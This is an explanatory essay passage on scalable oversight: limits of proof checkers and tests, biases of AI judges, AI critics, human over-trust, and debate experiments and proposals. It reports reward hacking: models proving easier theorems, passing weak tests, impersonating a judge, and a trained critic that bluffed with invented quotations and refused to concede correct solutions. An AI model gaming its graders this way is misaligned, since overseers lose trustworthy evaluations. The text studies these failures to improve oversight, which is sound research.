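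Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of an argument. But if the wrong sign were in the statement of the theorem, Lean could correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Subtler mismatches are also possible. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula with a subtraction may not mean what a mathematician expects. A theorem can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other, so that no object satisfies them and any conclusion follows.

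Someone who understands the subject must therefore read the statement and its definitions. This is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof, so an expert can do it more carefully. Agreeing on the statement before the model starts is safest. A model that writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts them, can earn the reward by proving something easier. The checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem is interesting, so journals and hiring committees still have to decide that.

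Other checks have a larger gap between what people can test and what they want. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a program earned full reward for passing the two easiest tests, but it could pass both and still be wrong. Scientific experiments have the same weakness. Researchers choose what a drug trial measures, and the trial may show that a medicine lowers blood pressure without showing that it prevents strokes. With outside checks, experts use their judgement to design the test rather than to assess each answer, so they can take more time over it. However, a mistake in the design affects every answer, and a model in training may learn to exploit it.

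### Do AI judges escape human cues?

Many tasks have no outside check and produce too many answers for people to rate, so developers use AI models as judges. Unlike a person, an AI judge doesn't get tired, and a developer can cheaply show it thousands of matched pairs. Staged disclosure is also easier, because a developer can start with a fresh copy that has never seen the irrelevant information.

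AI judges still respond to surface cues. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested whether references sway them. They took 200 answers to questions that require several facts and made a second version of each, adding source titles, citation markers and similar features but no new content, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Added length did not explain the preference, but source labels alone produced a strong one. Much the same experiment still needs to be done with human raters of AI answers.

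The effect depended on how close the answers were in quality. When the plain answer was only slightly more specific, GPT-5.5 still chose the one with citations about half the time. When the answer with citations lacked a necessary step in the reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the plain answer every time. As with the closely matched musicians, a cue that settles nearly every choice between equal options may rarely change the choice when one option is clearly better.

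Zhao and colleagues then told the judges to ignore citations, in increasingly strict terms. This removed the preference but led judges to call ties even when one answer was better. Under the strictest instructions, which required ties, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer in only 2% of the pairs where one answer lacked a step. It called nearly all the rest ties, although two human annotators had agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of the 100 pairs. The strictest version was a stress test, but with somewhat milder instructions Claude and DeepSeek also called more than a fifth of these pairs ties. The judges still recognised clearly wrong answers, so a developer who tested only those would have missed this problem.

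A two-step method worked better. The judge first reduced each answer to a record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations, and then compared the records. It picked the better answer at least 96.5% of the time, but cost five to six times as much as a single judgement. Because the first step includes listing missing support, much of the judging may happen there.

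Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested labels rather than citations. They asked six older models, including GPT-4o, to judge pairs of texts with invented labels, then swapped the labels and asked again. The judges tended to prefer texts labelled as written by an expert, then a human, then an AI model, then an unknown source. When one answer to a factual question was dated 1950 and the other 2025, the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the newer one. A date is arguably relevant to a scientific explanation, but GPT-4o never mentioned it in its written reasons, and the judges almost never mentioned the source labels. Swapping the labels is therefore a much better way to look for bias than reading an AI judge's explanations.

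Developers can leave such labels out, but a model's own style remains in its answers. Marioriyad and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which AI judges favoured their own text. If a developer used such a model to grade its own answers during training, the grades would reward the model's existing habits, including its mistakes.

An AI judge from another company might reduce this problem. It wouldn't remove biases that the two models share, perhaps because they were trained on similar text or human ratings. Two AI judges that agree may have the same bias, so developers still need a sample of answers that human experts have graded carefully, or that an outside check has shown to be right or wrong.

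## AI critics and debate as help for human judges

An AI model can also help a person judge instead of judging in their place. A rater who would never find the mistake in a 300-line program may be able to confirm it once an AI critic points out that line 212 divides by zero when the list is empty. Using critics this way is one approach to *scalable oversight*, research on how people can supervise AI systems that are better at a task than they are. It assumes that checking an objection is easier than finding it, and that raters can reject objections that are wrong.

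### Finding the planted flaw

OpenAI tested this idea before it released ChatGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. Some of the company's raters wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other raters found the flaw 27% of the time when they worked alone and 45% of the time when they could also see the model's criticisms, though they took slightly longer.

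The people who wrote the misleading summaries also checked whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 73% of those from unassisted raters and 71% of those from assisted ones, so the help didn't make raters noticeably more gullible. But assisted raters made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise some bad answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them, so raters wouldn't learn about those flaws from the models' criticisms.

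In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested AI critics on computer programs. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, and paid contractors to insert bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred the AI models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

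CriticGPT also invented bugs and flagged trivial ones more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms. When McAleese and colleagues had the critic raise more points, it became more thorough but also produced more false alarms.

False alarms matter most when few answers are faulty. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags eight of them along with 27 of the 90 sound ones. A rater who believes every objection will mark down 27 sound programs. A rater who judges nine in ten objections correctly will confirm about seven of the real bugs and accept about three of the false objections.

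OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who reviewed the answer with the criticism in view lowered its rating substantially 24% of the time. Without any criticism, second contractors did this for only 6% of answers rated flawless. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, reviewing only those would have exposed as many faulty answers as having a second contractor review all of them without criticism. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved ratings, and they warn that critics may introduce consistent biases.

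### When raters trust the helper

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an assistant that searches the web and writes a fact-checking report for raters. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on this work, Bridgers (2024) explained that a higher average accuracy can be misleading, because the assistant may help raters when it is right but make them less accurate than they would be alone when it is wrong. Raters may also ignore it when it is right. Her team was trying remedies such as showing the evidence without the assistant's verdict, or giving the reasons for several possible verdicts.

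In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of over-trust. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up.

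The suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Someone who accepted GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. The suggestions were also mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a beginner towards the right answer.

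Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who chatted with an unreliable model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. People who do this can outscore both the model and people working alone, but they catch none of the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, since harder questions probably led to longer conversations anyway.

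### Two models and a judge

A rater who sees only one side has to think of the objections to it. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI model supplies them:

1. The organiser takes a question with two possible answers and assigns one answer to each of two copies of a model.
2. Each copy writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. The copies reply to each other, pointing out errors and bringing new evidence. In some versions the judge can ask questions.
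4. The judge picks an answer. If the debate is part of training, the winner's reward is the loser's loss.

Supporters of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model that learns to win debates will learn to argue honestly, because its opponent is rewarded for exposing anything false.

In theory, debaters can also shrink a problem until a person can check it. Suppose one debater defends the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and the judge has time to check only one. The defender states the result at the halfway point. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, and the debaters divide that half the same way. After ten rounds, one step is left, and the judge checks it. Most arguments don't divide this neatly, and an opponent who can't tell which half is wrong may lose even when the defender's claim is false.

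### How much debate helps people

Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both with people as advisers and debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

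*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used the same kind of question but had AI models argue. Two later studies asked people about the real world instead of a hidden story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges in that study started with a false belief about the topic.

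| Judges' accuracy | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 60% | Lower than with debate | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61–63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 41–51% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

In the last two rows, "no help" is the accuracy of the same judges before they read anything, and the range covers the adviser and debate groups. Debate did better than a single adviser in all four studies, but the gains were much larger when the judges could not see the story. Those judges started with almost no information, and the debaters gave them genuine quotations.

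The judges' errors in the 2023 experiment are encouraging for debate. In 46% of the errors after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. With a single adviser, 52% of the errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the evidence, and a more skilful adviser would presumably obscure it better. Michael and colleagues added the single adviser partway through the study, when the judges already had months of practice, so practice is unlikely to explain debate's advantage. However, when GPT-4 did the arguing, debate was no better than a single adviser.

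Carro and colleagues' result is less robust. The debate group's percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 judges, and with so few, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The group also started at 41.3%, below chance. Judges who had guessed badly the first time would tend to score closer to 50% the second time, so luck could explain some of the rise. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

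Combining judges' verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. In a separate condition, judges discussed the question after reading a debate, but this did not improve their accuracy.

Debate has done less well when the judge already has all the relevant information. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that Google DeepMind had not found a benefit on general-knowledge and science questions with a weaker AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues had mixed results with AI judges. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that using debate to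 label answers for training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Training with an opponent

The debaters in most of these experiments had not trained against the judge. Kenton and colleagues, whose mathematics model learned to impersonate its AI judge, also trained a version in which one copy of the model solved a problem, another criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

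With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed near that level. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned bad habits. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words or fewer, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, the critic bluffed by inventing quotations and writing in capitals. They report that a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others also produced more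 accurate solutions and a critic that exploited the judge with spurious objections.

Another test rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although a critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. An honest debater may therefore be able to identify the correct answer but fail to convince the judge of it.

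### Can persuasion beat truth?

The main objection to debate is that it rewards persuading the judge, and AI models are already very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change strangers' views on British policy questions in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

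Much of the advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.6).

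This was a contest between persuaders who each had a listener to themselves, and most policy questions have no answer key. In a debate between copies of the same model, both sides write equally fast and equally well. A simple equation shows what that does and does not cancel:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{judge is right})}{P(\text{judge is wrong})} = t + (h - d) - m$$

Here $h$ and $d$ are the persuasive skills of the honest and dishonest debaters, $t$ is the advantage the honest debater gets from having the truth on its side, and $m$ is the judge's existing bias towards the wrong answer. If the debaters are equally skilled, $h - d$ is zero, however eloquent they both are. With $t = 1$, the judge is then right 73% of the time if $m = 0$, but 38% of the time if $m = 1.5$.

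Better debaters may still help by increasing $t$, since they find more evidence and expose more lies. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the AI debaters became more persuasive. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, though Michael noted in his talk that the AI judge in that comparison believed the adviser about 90% of the time. He added that he and his colleagues later trained a better-calibrated judge, and that stronger debaters still made it more accurate.

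Equal word limits don't guarantee a fair contest either. A dishonest debater can make ten false claims in 100 words, while an honest one may need 40 words to refute each. Michael responds to worries about manipulation by saying that the opponent can point out the manipulation and the judge can refuse to accept arguments made in bad faith. If one proven lie loses the debate, the honest side needs to refute only one claim. But the judge must recognise that the refutation is correct, and a shared misconception could prevent that.

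### Letting the opponent overturn some judgements

In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and now at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a way to allow for such misconceptions. He assumes that people answer most questions correctly but that nobody knows which ones they get wrong. If $H(x)$ is the human answer to question $x$, and questions come from a distribution $\mu$, the assumption is

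$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\,[\,H(x)\ \text{is wrong}\,] \le \varepsilon$$

One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all questions and change the human answers to them however he likes. Alice wins only if her argument holds up under every change Bob is allowed to make. If people are wrong on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions, Bob can correct every mistake that she relies on.

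Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can overturn ten answers. If Alice's claim needs three particular judgements to be right, Bob overturns one of them and the claim falls. If it rests on a majority of 25 separate judgements that all support it, he can overturn ten, but the remaining 15 still outnumber them and the claim stands. With $N$ equally likely questions, a claim that rests on a majority of $n$ unanimous judgements survives when

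$$n > 2\varepsilon N$$

In this example Alice needs at least 21 judgements. If $\varepsilon$ were 5%, she would need 101.

The drawback of this protection is that a true claim that depends on three correct judgements also loses, so losing under this rule doesn't mean a claim is false. Alice can also reach 25 by asking the same thing in 25 ways only if people's answers are as reliable as the assumption requires. If one misconception made all 25 answers wrong, people would be wrong on at least 2.5% of the questions, and the 1% assumption would be false.

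Bob can't write out his choices for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of him, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the debate depends on a human answer, the organisers ask Cliff whether to reject it, then reset him so that he treats every question independently. They also test him on a random sample to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would need to have worked out a good strategy in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

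### What the proposal still lacks

Irving himself pointed out a problem with the distribution $\mu$. Trained debaters may steer the argument towards strange questions that people rarely face and may get wrong much more often than usual. Suppose a debate depends on 50 such questions, which make up 0.5% of the questions people ordinarily face. If the 1% limit applies to ordinary questions, Bob can overturn all 50, and no claim that rests on them can win, whether it is true or false. If the limit applies to the questions that come up in debates, Bob can overturn only 1% of them, even though people may get half of them wrong.

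Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of such proposals, asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers. Such teams would catch careless mistakes, but their members may share the misconception they are meant to detect, as happened when the examiners all missed a match in a twisted fingerprint.

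His other suggestion was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this chooses $\varepsilon$ to keep the system competitive, not to make it safe. A developer who did this would know how much error the system could tolerate, but not whether people made more errors than that.

The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, an honest debater might be unable to find the flaw in a long argument that a dishonest one deliberately made hard to check. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this with a new version of debate that, under certain assumptions, lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Irving had hoped to see whether such a result could be combined with his rule for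 overturning judgements.

The problem of mistaken judges was still open in 2026. Carro and colleagues describe a paper from that year in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and call for solutions. One solution they suggest is a jury of varied judges, who are less likely to share a misconception. Carro and colleagues' own tests give this some support. Discussion raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven AI models from 58% to 64% but did not improve panels of copies of one model. However, the debaters in those tests argued for assigned statements and could not search for claims that the whole jury would get wrong.
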